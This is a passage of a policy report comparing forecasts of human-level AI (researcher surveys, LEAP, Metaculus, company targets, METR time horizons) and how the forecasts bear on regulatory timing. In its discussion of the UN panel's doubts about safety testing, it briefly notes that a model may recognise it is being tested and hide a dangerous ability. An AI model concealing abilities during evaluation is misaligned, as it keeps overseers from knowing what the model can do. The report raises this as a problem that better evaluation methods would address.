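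The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, was under no such restriction and introduced the report by telling governments "do not wait". A United Nations (2026) press release quotes him as saying that the cost of waiting is rising. A journalist or minister who heard only his opening remarks could have thought the scientists were recommending urgent action. They had described AI as advancing faster than people's ability to measure or govern it, which supports urgency, but they had not weighed the drawbacks of waiting against those of acting early.

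### The evidence dilemma

Bengio's teams call the choice between acting on limited evidence and waiting for more the evidence dilemma. Bengio wrote in 2025 that measures governments adopt on limited evidence might prove ineffective or unnecessary, but that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared, or even make it impossible to reduce the risk if AI suddenly improved. The 2026 team added that early action can entrench measures that don't work. The UN panel's summary covers only the danger of waiting, which is that it might be too late to act by the time the evidence exists, so it amounts to an argument for acting early.

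A sceptic can object that this argument justifies almost anything. Evidence about a new danger is always thin at first, so an official could cite the lack of evidence as a reason to quickly adopt any measure against any technology that people fear.

The objection defeats the one-sided version. The full version names two costs, and an official still has to compare them. Suppose a harm would cost L, a measure would prevent a share r of it, and acting now would cost C more than waiting for firm evidence. Waiting does damage only if the harm arrives before a later response could take effect, which has some probability q. Acting now is then worthwhile when

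q × r × L > C

If the harm would cost £100 billion and the measure would prevent half of it, a q of 10% justifies an extra cost of up to £5 billion, and a q of 1% justifies up to £500 million. Weak evidence can therefore justify cheap measures against large harms, but the size of q limits how expensive they can be.

Surveys of AI researchers provide only indirect evidence about the probability of a loss of control over AI, because they forecast when human-level AI will arrive and control could be lost before then. Bengio's 2025 summary gives no figure for this probability, so officials can't use it to calculate the risk. He reported that some experts considered a loss of control within the next several years implausible, some considered it likely, and others saw a modest risk that deserved attention because of its severity.

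The value of q also depends on how long a response takes. In 2024 Bengio wrote that if the risk of losing control proves large, reducing it could require fundamental progress on technical problems, and that it was unclear whether this would take many years. If it takes decades, q could be high even for AI that arrives in the 2040s.

Another dispute is over how much warning governments will get. Large language models have sometimes gained abilities that smaller ones lacked, such as adding large numbers accurately when prompted to work step by step. If dangerous abilities appear that suddenly, evidence of them will come late. But some researchers have found that some apparently sudden abilities develop gradually when measured on a smoother scale, so officials who track the right measures might see them coming, which would make the dilemma less severe.

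Governments can also lower C by making measures conditional. Safeguards that begin only when a test detects a dangerous ability cost little until then. Governments can also require developers to provide evidence that a model is safe before releasing it, so that the developer bears the consequences when evidence is missing. Bengio described both approaches in 2025 as ways to reduce the dilemma.

Both depend on reliable tests, and the United Nations panel gives several reasons to doubt them. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own systems, and government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. A model may have memorised the answers during training, or it may recognise that it is being tested and hide a dangerous ability. The panel proposed tests that require AI to act in realistic settings, methods for inspecting a model's internal workings, and monitoring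 after release. It concluded that the dilemma was "serious but not insurmountable". Better tests would show governments sooner what the newest models can do, but not how long it will be before much more capable ones arrive, so officials would still need a forecast for any measure that takes years to prepare.

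## Survey medians compared with company forecasts and forecasting platforms

By late November 2026, officials could find published forecasts for human-level AI ranging from 2027 to 2098. The newest came from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI quickly takes over its own development. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. They mean a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

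The table compares this forecast with the others. The Metaculus dates are from the platform's question list of 26 July 2026. OpenAI restated its target in a September 2026 post, *Research acceleration*.

| Source | When | Milestone | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher survey | December 2024 | HLMI: machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 |
| Researcher survey | December 2024 | Full automation of labour | 50% by 2098 |
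| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if it happens, median 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same | 80% before 2100; if it happens, median 2047 |
| Cybernews poll of 103 researchers | October 2026 | AI does a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person | 22.3% say already, 24.3% within two years, 19.4% in three to five |
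| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | August 2025 | AI with all the cognitive abilities people have | Maybe 2030–2035, possibly near the start |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | June 2025 | "Powerful AI" | Could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027 |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |
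| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |

OpenAI's date is a goal, given without a probability, and Clark's is a date by which he thought success was possible. Neither is an estimate of when the chance of success reaches 50%, so a survey median would probably be later than both even if everyone held the same beliefs.

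### How much of the gap comes from definitions

The effect of a definition is clearest when one group gives dates for two milestones. In December 2024, researchers put full automation of labour 56 years after HLMI, although the two sound nearly identical. On Metaculus, the harder of the two questions has a date four years later than the easier one. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger thezvi also complains of the debate in November 2026 that people who argue over timelines are often talking about different things.

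OpenAI's target is an automated AI researcher, which needs to be good at only one job, so someone could expect it in 2028 and still agree with the survey that HLMI will probably not arrive before 2042. The two dates conflict only if automated researchers would quickly build systems that can do everything else. Lifland and colleagues think they might, which is why their two forecasts are so close together. Part of the gap between OpenAI's date and the survey's therefore comes from different definitions, and the rest from disagreement about how fast AI would improve once it did its own research.

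The researchers' median date for HLMI is eight years earlier than the LEAP experts' for AGI, although HLMI is the harder milestone in both scope and cost. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI for its LEAP panel as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Some of the difference may come from LEAP's requirements that the system be on sale and that most of the panel recognise it as AGI, since the researchers were asked only about feasibility. LEAP also includes economists and policy specialists.

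The gap between LEAP's forecasts and the companies' is mostly a disagreement about timing rather than definitions. Hassabis was describing roughly the same thing as LEAP's AGI and thought it might come by 2035, which LEAP's experts think is unlikely.

### Why "2050" misstates the LEAP result

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel two linked questions. Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and then the year in which they would expect this if it happened. The median expert's answers were 80% and 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. All three years assume that AGI arrives this century. To get the overall chance by each year, an official has to multiply by 0.8:

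- by 2039, 0.8 × 0.25 = 20%
- by 2050, 0.8 × 0.50 = 40%
- by 2065, 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%

The overall chance therefore reaches 50% some time between 2050 and 2065, or around 2057 if the probability is spread evenly over those years. This is approximate, because multiplying two medians doesn't give exactly the same result as multiplying each expert's two answers and then taking the median. Still, the figure comparable with the survey's 2042 is nearer 2057 than 2050, so the gap is 15 years rather than eight. The 20% chance by 2039 is also worth quoting to a department that has to plan for early arrival, because someone who hears only "2050" would probably guess a lower figure.

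The mistake is easy to make because the institute's heading gives the median forecast as 2050 without the condition. A footnote to the post also describes AGI differently, as AI that beats *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

The institute made a more serious error in reporting its first results. The version of *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* released on 10 November 2025 gave the average expert's forecast as a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match a "rapid" scenario, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and compresses years of research into days. But the question had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose "rapid" as the best description at the end of 2030, so the 23% was a predicted share of votes, not a probability.

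An expert's forecast of the panel's vote can differ greatly from her own probability. Suppose she gives rapid progress a 10% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it even if it doesn't, because people disagree about what counts. Her best estimate of the vote is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 15%, or about 23%, more than twice her probability. Another expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance and expects the panel to vote unanimously and correctly would also answer 23%, so readers can't recover the experts' probabilities from the published average.

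Readers pointed this out the same month, and the institute reworded the finding to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Asking about a vote made sense because the institute can check the result in 2030, whereas nobody can check objectively whether progress was "rapid". The error had little effect on the rest of the paper, which covered 18 questions. But the institute had used the 23% to compare its experts with company leaders, the comparison an official would most want to quote. At least one copy of the first release is still online with the old wording.

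### Who has seen the newest systems

Company staff work with models that outsiders haven't tested, and in November 2026 there was unusually good evidence that this matters. METR, which developed the time-horizon measure, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic studying how fast its models were improving. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration.

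Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 times. METR's was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* makes the point more strongly, saying that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace had barely changed. If so, most survey respondents and Metaculus users have been judging the speed of progress from incomplete data. Similarly, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that policymakers have difficulty getting a strong sense of how fast the research is going because most of it happens inside the leading companies.

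But the people with access also have a stake in the answer, as GO-Science pointed out in 2023. Anthropic was preparing to go public when METR did its study, and investors may like to hear that a company's models are improving faster, although Anthropic's chief executive was openly calling for the industry to slow down. Anthropic also had the right to redact the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

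That may well be right, but it leaves officials relying on the judgement of METR, which gets its access at the discretion of the companies it examines. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that a sceptic thought the study "is missing too much", and that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, also called for far more concrete evidence.

Access also doesn't guarantee good judgement. In informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

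It isn't clear how much access changes a person's forecast. Field and colleagues found a divide between company and academic researchers in their 25 interviews, but LEAP found only small differences among its computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. LEAP's industry group is a poor test, though, because only 20 of its 76 members worked for one of five leading AI companies, and the other 56 presumably had little more access than the academics.

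Forecasters outside the AI companies may have non-commercial interests. Lifland and colleagues called for a pause or a substantial slowdown in the same post as their forecast, and LEAP receives money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds work on AI risk. Neither fact shows that the forecasts are wrong, but an official who discounts a company's date because of who benefits should also consider who benefits from these forecasts.

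The sources also differ in who chooses to answer. Only 10% of the researchers invited in December 2024 replied, and anyone can forecast on Metaculus, which probably attracts people already interested in AI. LEAP reduces this self-selection by recruiting 339 experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult. They spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, so their answers are probably more considered than most. The Cybernews poll is the weakest of the group. About two-thirds of its 103 respondents said AGI existed or would arrive within five years, yet 52.4% also said it needed a fundamental breakthrough. Unless many people skipped a question, at least 18% gave both answers. The two views can be consistent, but the overlap suggests that some respondents hadn't thought about the question for long.

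### Who has been right so far

Nobody has a track record of forecasting AGI, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that experts' knowledge of AI systems doesn't make up for this. Officials therefore have to look at how well the same groups did on nearer-term forecasts.

Most forecasters underestimated recent AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts somewhat less. The score on FrontierMath, which had already passed the LEAP experts' forecast for 2030, reached 94% in September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July. The Forecasting Research Institute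 wrote of its own panel, in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

One LEAP forecast went out of date while the survey was open. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel predicted the longest task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. On 8 May, METR added a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

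The researcher survey did worst on mathematics. In the 2023 wave, as VentureBeat reported, respondents expected AI to solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 27 years, by 2050. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous problems, each with a million-dollar prize. By December 2024 the median had moved four years later, to about 2054, although the HLMI median had moved five years earlier, to 2042. These dates are hard to reconcile, because machines that outperform mathematicians at everything from 2042 should solve some of these problems soon afterwards. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved one. Mathematicians may take years to validate the proof, but if it holds, the milestone came 28 years before the researchers' median. One early result can't refute a forecast of a 50% chance by 2054, but it does suggest that researchers hadn't thought hard about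 the question.

Todd is not a neutral judge of these forecasts, since he sits on the LEAP panel and has argued since March 2025 that AGI by 2030 is a serious possibility. But he also reports that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected little effect on employment or GDP by now. Forecasters underestimated the pace of progress mostly on questions about tests and revenue, which do not directly measure whether a machine can do every job.

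Company leaders were a little too optimistic, in Todd's judgement, and what they said would happen in six months tended to take between six and 18. The anonymously compiled *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) is much harsher. As of 4 September it had resolved five well-known predictions and counted four as missed, including Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and one each from Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are a very small sample, and one of the misses is Geoffrey Hinton's old remark about radiologists. The two verdicts are also less opposed than they look, because the ledger counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, while Todd counts it as a near miss.

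Todd's rule gives officials a rough way to use a company date. OpenAI's target was 18 months away when the company restated it in September 2026. If reaching it takes one to three times that long, it would arrive between March 2028 and March 2031. The rule comes from short forecasts about things that were already close, so it may not work for a harder goal.

Specialist forecasters have missed too. METR's Anthropic study surprised the AI Futures Project less than three months after the Project last updated its model. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI had sped up progress by 1.7 times, but in August even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of that by November. They revised their forecast sharply. thezvi, who shares most of their worries, thinks some people are now overreacting and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat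 under 50%. Metaculus's medians moved later between 2025 and 2026, even though AI was passing many tests early in that period. It is too soon to say whether that was a mistake, because neither of the two questions had resolved by July.

Overall, the record gives officials a reason to shift survey medians earlier, but not a way to calculate by how much.

### Why officials like trend data

GO-Science in June 2026 and the UN panel in July both used METR's time horizons to describe the pace of progress. The measure is appealing because METR tests systems instead of asking for opinions, publishes a new figure when an important model comes out, and doesn't need a definition of AGI. A panel can also agree that time horizons have increased even if it can't agree on when AGI will arrive.

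A model usually succeeds less often on tasks that take people longer, and METR fits a curve to this. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where h is the 50% time horizon and k is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half.

The fit works well if the set includes plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than h. By May 2026 the best models were succeeding on most of METR's tasks, so few tasks were long enough to show where the models start to fail. METR warned that month, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. Small errors in the success rate change the estimated horizon a lot because the curve is fairly flat. If h is 16 hours and k is 0.85, which roughly match the early Mythos model,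 raising the success rate on 16-hour tasks from 50% to 55% moves the horizon to about 20 hours.

METR added much longer tasks in November, in the update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The human times for the longest tasks are estimates (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026), presumably because paying experts to spend weeks on each one would be slow and expensive. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

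Getting from a working week to a working year takes a 50-fold increase, or between five and six doublings. If doublings take 3.6 months each, AI would get there in the summer of 2028. If they take seven months, as in GO-Science's annex, it would get there in early 2030. Both dates depend on the trend continuing and on the headline success rate of 50%.

It is harder to say what a year-long horizon would mean, because METR's tasks are mostly ones a computer can check, and AI companies can train models directly on work of that kind. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, which requires judgement, its staff found none of the results useful. Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data that OpenAI and Google have released about real work inside the companies. At 80% success, the length of task that AI could handle at OpenAI grew much more slowly between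 June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. His case is incomplete because he has little such data from Anthropic, which is the most important company to check since METR found the acceleration there.

Forecasters who rely on the trend in AI time horizons admit that it doesn't give a date by itself. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) says it is unclear what time horizon would let AI replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite one would. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had cut his own threshold from three years to one because a new model impressed him. If time horizons double every four months, that change alone moves his forecast about six months earlier. An official who prefers trend data to opinion still depends on somebody's opinion about the threshold, and usually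 can't see that opinion.

### Which official documents compared the sources

The table covers the main documents from the earlier sections. It leaves out hearings, where witnesses chose their own evidence.

| Document | Forecasts of AI progress it names | Reason given to trust one source more |
|---|---|---|
| White House, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) | Researcher survey, private-sector opinion | None |
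| White House research plan (2016) | None ("most AI researchers") | None |
| Congressional Research Service (2019, 2020) | None ("Experts generally agree") | None |
| GO-Science, *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023) | Surveys, platforms, company staff, consulted experts | Companies have commercial interests, but know more about their next models |
| UK government, *Frontier AI* (2023) | Surveys, company leaders, forecasts from computing costs | None, but notes the surveys' response rates |
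| GO-Science scenarios (2024) | None (consulted experts) | None |
| International safety reports (2024, 2025) | None ("some experts") | None |
| International safety report (2026) | Expert and superforecaster forecasts of narrow results, OECD scenarios | None |
| GO-Science scenarios (2026) | Measured trends, a company leader's essay | None, but notes the limits of the trends |
| UN panel (2026) | Measured trends | None |

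Policymakers have rarely weighed these sources together, and mostly did so in the autumn of 2023. Only the two British papers from that year put researcher surveys next to company dates and a third kind of forecast. The White House named two kinds of source in 2016 but did not compare them. GO-Science is the only body in the table that discussed whom to believe, and it considered forecasters' vested interests and access but not their track records. *Frontier AI* did cite one exercise that had scored researchers' earlier predictions.

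Since 2023 the documents have relied less on opinion and more on measurement. This may be wise, because forecasts that name a date have done badly, but an official reading any of the three 2026 documents can't compare the trend with what researchers, companies or forecasting platforms expect it to lead to. Timing explains a little of this, since LEAP didn't exist before June 2025 and its AGI forecast came too late for the safety report in February and probably for GO-Science's scenarios in June. But the researchers' 2047 median and the Metaculus questions were available to all three.

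*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, is the closest any publication bearing an official institution's name comes to treating the researcher survey and LEAP together. It names both as sources on what AI will be able to do. The paper carries the usual statement that its views are the authors' own. Ezra Karger, who works at the bank, is also the corresponding author of the LEAP paper.

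## Arguments for urgency or caution, and whether the surveys changed decisions

The same survey can support opposite conclusions. In the 2023 wave, respondents gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. An official could cite the 2027 date to argue for preparing now or the 2047 date to argue for waiting.

### The argument for waiting

Step by step, the argument for waiting is:

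1. Researchers give HLMI less than an even chance of arriving before 2040.
2. By then, governments will know much more about AI's dangers and about which rules work.
3. Rules that rest on today's thin evidence could do lasting harm.
4. Governments should therefore put off costly rules until they know more.

The worry about harmful rules is reasonable. *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), from Washington State's public affairs broadcaster TVW, reports that some sceptics expect talk of an AI doomsday to produce rules that favour large technology companies over smaller competitors. It also quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger". If he is right, a premature rule could do damage that is hard to undo.

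But waiting is safe only if there is still time to act once better evidence arrives, and a median forecast can't show whether there will be. Serious harm could also come well before HLMI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert on its LEAP panel gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. If such an event happened, the experts thought it was equally likely to come by 2035 or later. Multiplying the two probabilities gives roughly a 31% chance by 2035, several years before the earliest survey median for HLMI. An event that kills 50 people, such as a transport accident, would be far less severe than losing control of AI, but safety law exists to prevent accidents of this size.

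Researchers' forecasts of decades are also doubtful. They expected AI to solve a famous mathematical problem much later than it apparently did, and Todd estimates that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers would have called alarmist. Revenue has been higher than in the scenario, where the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year at that time.

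In an earlier comparison, Epoch AI scored forecasts of AI progress in 2025 and found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 did slightly worse than those who expected it later, but the difference was not statistically significant. People can agree on next year's test scores and still disagree about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI's example is Eli Lifland, who had a median of around 2031 for AGI, and Ege Erdil, co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. Accuracy over one year is therefore weak evidence about which of them is right about 2040.

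### The argument for preparing now

The argument for urgency starts from the other end of the curve:

1. Researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027.
2. A 10% chance of something very dangerous is too high to ignore.
3. Governments need years to prepare.
4. They should therefore start now, even though HLMI will probably arrive much later.

The jump from "HLMI" to "something very dangerous" is the weakest part of the argument. The survey's 10% is the chance that HLMI arrives, and the chance of disaster is smaller unless HLMI is certain to cause one. The two are easy to confuse because 10% also appears in studies of harm. In June 2026, GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) announced a study in which 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody took further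 action. Neil Thompson of MIT, who co-wrote the study, said that people would treat risks of that size as "intolerable" in nuclear power or aviation. His comparison fits the study's 10%, though the study also counted a financial loss above $100 billion as a catastrophe, a much lower bar than a million deaths. Applying it to the survey's 10% would require an estimate of how likely HLMI is to cause a disaster.

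The study also supports early preparation for a reason that doesn't depend on when HLMI arrives. When the experts assumed that governments and companies would take reasonable, cost-effective measures, the number of risks above 10% fell from 18 to five. If they are right, fairly cheap measures would prevent a lot of harm.

The individual answers behind the 10% also varied widely. Adamczewski's reanalysis for AI Impacts gives the raw answers of respondents who estimated the chance of HLMI within ten years (by 2033). The average was 18.3% and the median was 10%, with a 15th percentile of 0% and an 85th percentile of 50%. The average is higher than the median because a minority think early arrival quite likely. An official who can't tell who is right has good reason to use the average, but shouldn't describe it as what most researchers believe.

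The respondents don't agree that governments should slow AI down. Portfolio reports that in the December 2024 wave, 34% would be most optimistic about the future if AI developed faster over the next five years, 29% chose the current speed and 34% chose slower. They agreed much more about safety research, which 72% wanted to increase. Anyone who cites their forecast as a reason to slow down or speed up is adding a judgement that about two-thirds of them did not make.

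By November 2026, prominent advocates of urgency were relying on evidence other than the surveys. Mother Jones identifies METR's study of Anthropic as the most influential new evidence behind their warnings. It quotes Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who now expects an "intelligence explosion" in 2027, and Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who sees a "reasonable chance" of a disaster with very many deaths within six months. The magazine says even most people in this community think such extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away. A survey from 2023 must seem mild next to these warnings. If 2027 ends without HLMI, advocates will also need another date, because they will no longer be able to cite the survey's 10% chance of HLMI by then.

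### How long a law takes

The claim that governments need years to prepare is easier to test. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the last of its duties for high-risk systems now apply from August 2028, a little over seven years later. A law proposed in 2026 that moved at the same speed would be fully in force in about 2033, so lawmakers need to know how likely human-level AI is by then.

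If the probability in the 2023 survey rises in a straight line from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, the chance of HLMI by 2033 is

10% + (6/20) × 40 points = 22%

The real curve isn't straight. In Adamczewski's table, it reaches 20% in 2031, and a straight line drawn from there gives 24% by 2033. The average answer from respondents asked directly about 2033 was lower, at 18%.

For the December 2024 wave, the figure published in the press is 2042, the year by which the chance of human-level AI reaches 50%. If the year for a 10% chance is still 2027, linear interpolation gives a chance by 2033 of 10% + (6/15) × 40 points = 26%. Not having the 10% year makes little difference, because any year from 2026 to 2029 gives a result between 22% and 28%.

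| Source | What arrives | Chance by 2033 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 survey, straight line | HLMI | 22% |
| 2023 survey, direct answers | HLMI | 18% (average), 10% (median) |
| December 2024 survey, if the 10% year is 2027 | HLMI | 26% |
| LEAP experts | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Below 20% |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system" | Just over 50% |

The Metaculus figure is more than twice the survey's, partly because a system could meet the Metaculus question's conditions without reaching HLMI. Definitions can't explain all the differences, though, because LEAP's figure is the lowest of the combined forecasts even though its AGI is also an easier milestone than HLMI. Lawmakers should choose the milestone that matches the bill. For example, a bill about office jobs doesn't need to wait for machines that can do physical work.

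All of the survey figures also need correcting because HLMI had not arrived by November 2026, so the probability that respondents gave to earlier dates no longer counts. If eight of the first ten percentage points in the 2023 survey fell before then, the chance by 2033 drops from 22% to (22 − 8)/(100 − 8), or about 15%. AI has improved faster than most forecasters expected, which is a reason to raise the figure again, but this calculation doesn't show by how much.

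The 22% chance that a law comes too late applies even if lawmakers propose it immediately, so the case for acting now depends on how much waiting would add to that chance. A law proposed in 2030 would be in force in about 2037, when the straight line gives 30%. Four years of delay therefore add eight points on the 2023 survey and about 11 on the newer one. These increases, multiplied by the chance that HLMI does harm the law would have prevented, are the figures to use in weighing the evidence dilemma. They are large enough to justify a cheap law now, but probably too small by themselves to justify a very expensive one.

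Seven years is also slow for an urgent rule. The Commission's powers over makers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2026, a little over five years after it proposed the law, even though the original draft had no rules for such models. At that speed, a law proposed in 2026 would apply from about 2031, when the straight-line estimate is 18%.

Governments that already have the powers can act much faster. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 12 June 2026 the US government used an export-control directive to suspend foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The median expert on the institute's panel gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would block an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. These experts seem to expect governments to move faster than the AI Act did. Lawmakers could therefore shorten the lead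 time by creating emergency powers early and writing detailed rules later, although such powers could be misused.

### Whether officials should use these numbers at all

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject this kind of calculation for the most extreme risks. They accept that waiting for firm evidence of such a risk may mean acting too late, but argue that governments have to set priorities and already spend little effort on possibilities such as alien invasion. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from physics. Extinction by AI has no past cases and no theory that predicts it, so estimates of its probability are personal judgements, and writing them as percentages makes them look more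 solid than they are.

The survey answers on extinction give reason for caution about using them to set policy. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) analysed the responses of the 1,321 researchers who answered the general question in 2023 about AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median answer was 5% and the average was 16.2%, but the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. A policy that makes sense if the risk is 70% would be absurd if it is 0%. Gizmodo quotes a statement by the survey's organisers that experts' predictions are not "a reliable guide to objective truth".

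The objection is weaker against forecasts of arrival dates. No one can score a forecast of extinction, but researchers also forecast narrower milestones, and some of those forecasts can already be checked. Their record is poor, mostly because forecasters expected progress too late, but officials can at least correct for a known error of that kind. Arrival forecasts also vary less than the answers on extinction, with combined forecasts for 2033 ranging from below 20% to just over 50%. When an official multiplies a chance of arrival by a chance of catastrophe, most of the uncertainty in the result comes from the chance of catastrophe.

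A ministry that refuses to use a number still makes an assumption about timing. If it puts off a decision for five years, it is acting as if little will go wrong in that time. Narayanan and Kapoor also have a view on timing. They argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will spread through the economy over decades, which makes caution about new restrictions easier to defend. They may well be right, but an opponent can reasonably ask how confident they are and how the policy would change if the effects came in ten years.

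Both sides agree on measures that are worth taking no matter when HLMI arrives, which probably include incident reporting and safety research. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would help even if the risk turned out to be negligible, and someone who expects HLMI in 2030 would support most of them. The two sides disagree about restrictions on training large models, which Narayanan and Kapoor oppose, and a probability estimate matters most for decisions of this kind.

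One way round the problem is to use the evidence dilemma formula to find the probability at which a measure breaks even. A measure that costs £1 billion and halves a harm of £100 billion is worth its cost if the chance of the harm coming before a later response could work is above 1/(0.5 × 100), or 2%. An official then only has to judge whether the chance is above 2%, which is easier than choosing between 15% and 26%. For some measures, every credible forecast will fall on the same side of that threshold. Where forecasts fall on both sides, Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies in full, and the decision depends on how much the government is willing to pay for insurance against the harm.

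### Citation, belief and decisions

A survey can influence government in three ways that are easy to confuse. Officials can cite a figure, they can believe it, or the government can make a decision that a different figure would have changed. There is plenty of evidence that officials cite the figures, a little about whether they believe them, and almost none about whether the figures changed decisions.

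Katja Grace writes in AI Impacts' FAQ that the 2016 survey was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017. That ranking measures general attention, most of it presumably from the press and social media. Adamczewski found that people reported the HLMI result far more widely than the much later dates for full automation of labour, so officials are most likely to see the earlier HLMI date.

Figures also change as people repeat them. In TVW's programme, Aaron Scher of MIRI described the median view in the AI Impacts survey as roughly a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone if people go on building it. The 10% matches the December 2024 median, which had doubled from 5% in 2023. But the question also covers permanent and severe disempowerment that leaves people alive, isn't conditional on people continuing to build AI, and sets no deadline. A legislator therefore can't use the survey's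 most quoted figure to judge how soon to act.

Chatbots may now be spreading such figures too. Kauk put the extinction question to 241 language models, and their median answer was 10%. Surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources were mentioned in 18% of their explanations. Kauk warns that AI systems may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among people. An official who asks a chatbot for the risk could get a figure close to a survey median without knowing its source.

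Officials' beliefs about timing often differ from the figures in their documents. In 2016 the White House cited a survey that gave a date of 2040, but endorsed "decades" instead. Ben Buchanan, President Biden's special adviser on AI, told the *New York Times* journalist Ezra Klein in March 2025 that he expected extraordinarily capable AI within a couple of years, quite likely during Donald Trump's presidency. The median date in the newest published survey was then 2047. The survey's 10% chance of human-level AI by 2027 might have encouraged Buchanan, but it could not have been the basis for "quite likely".

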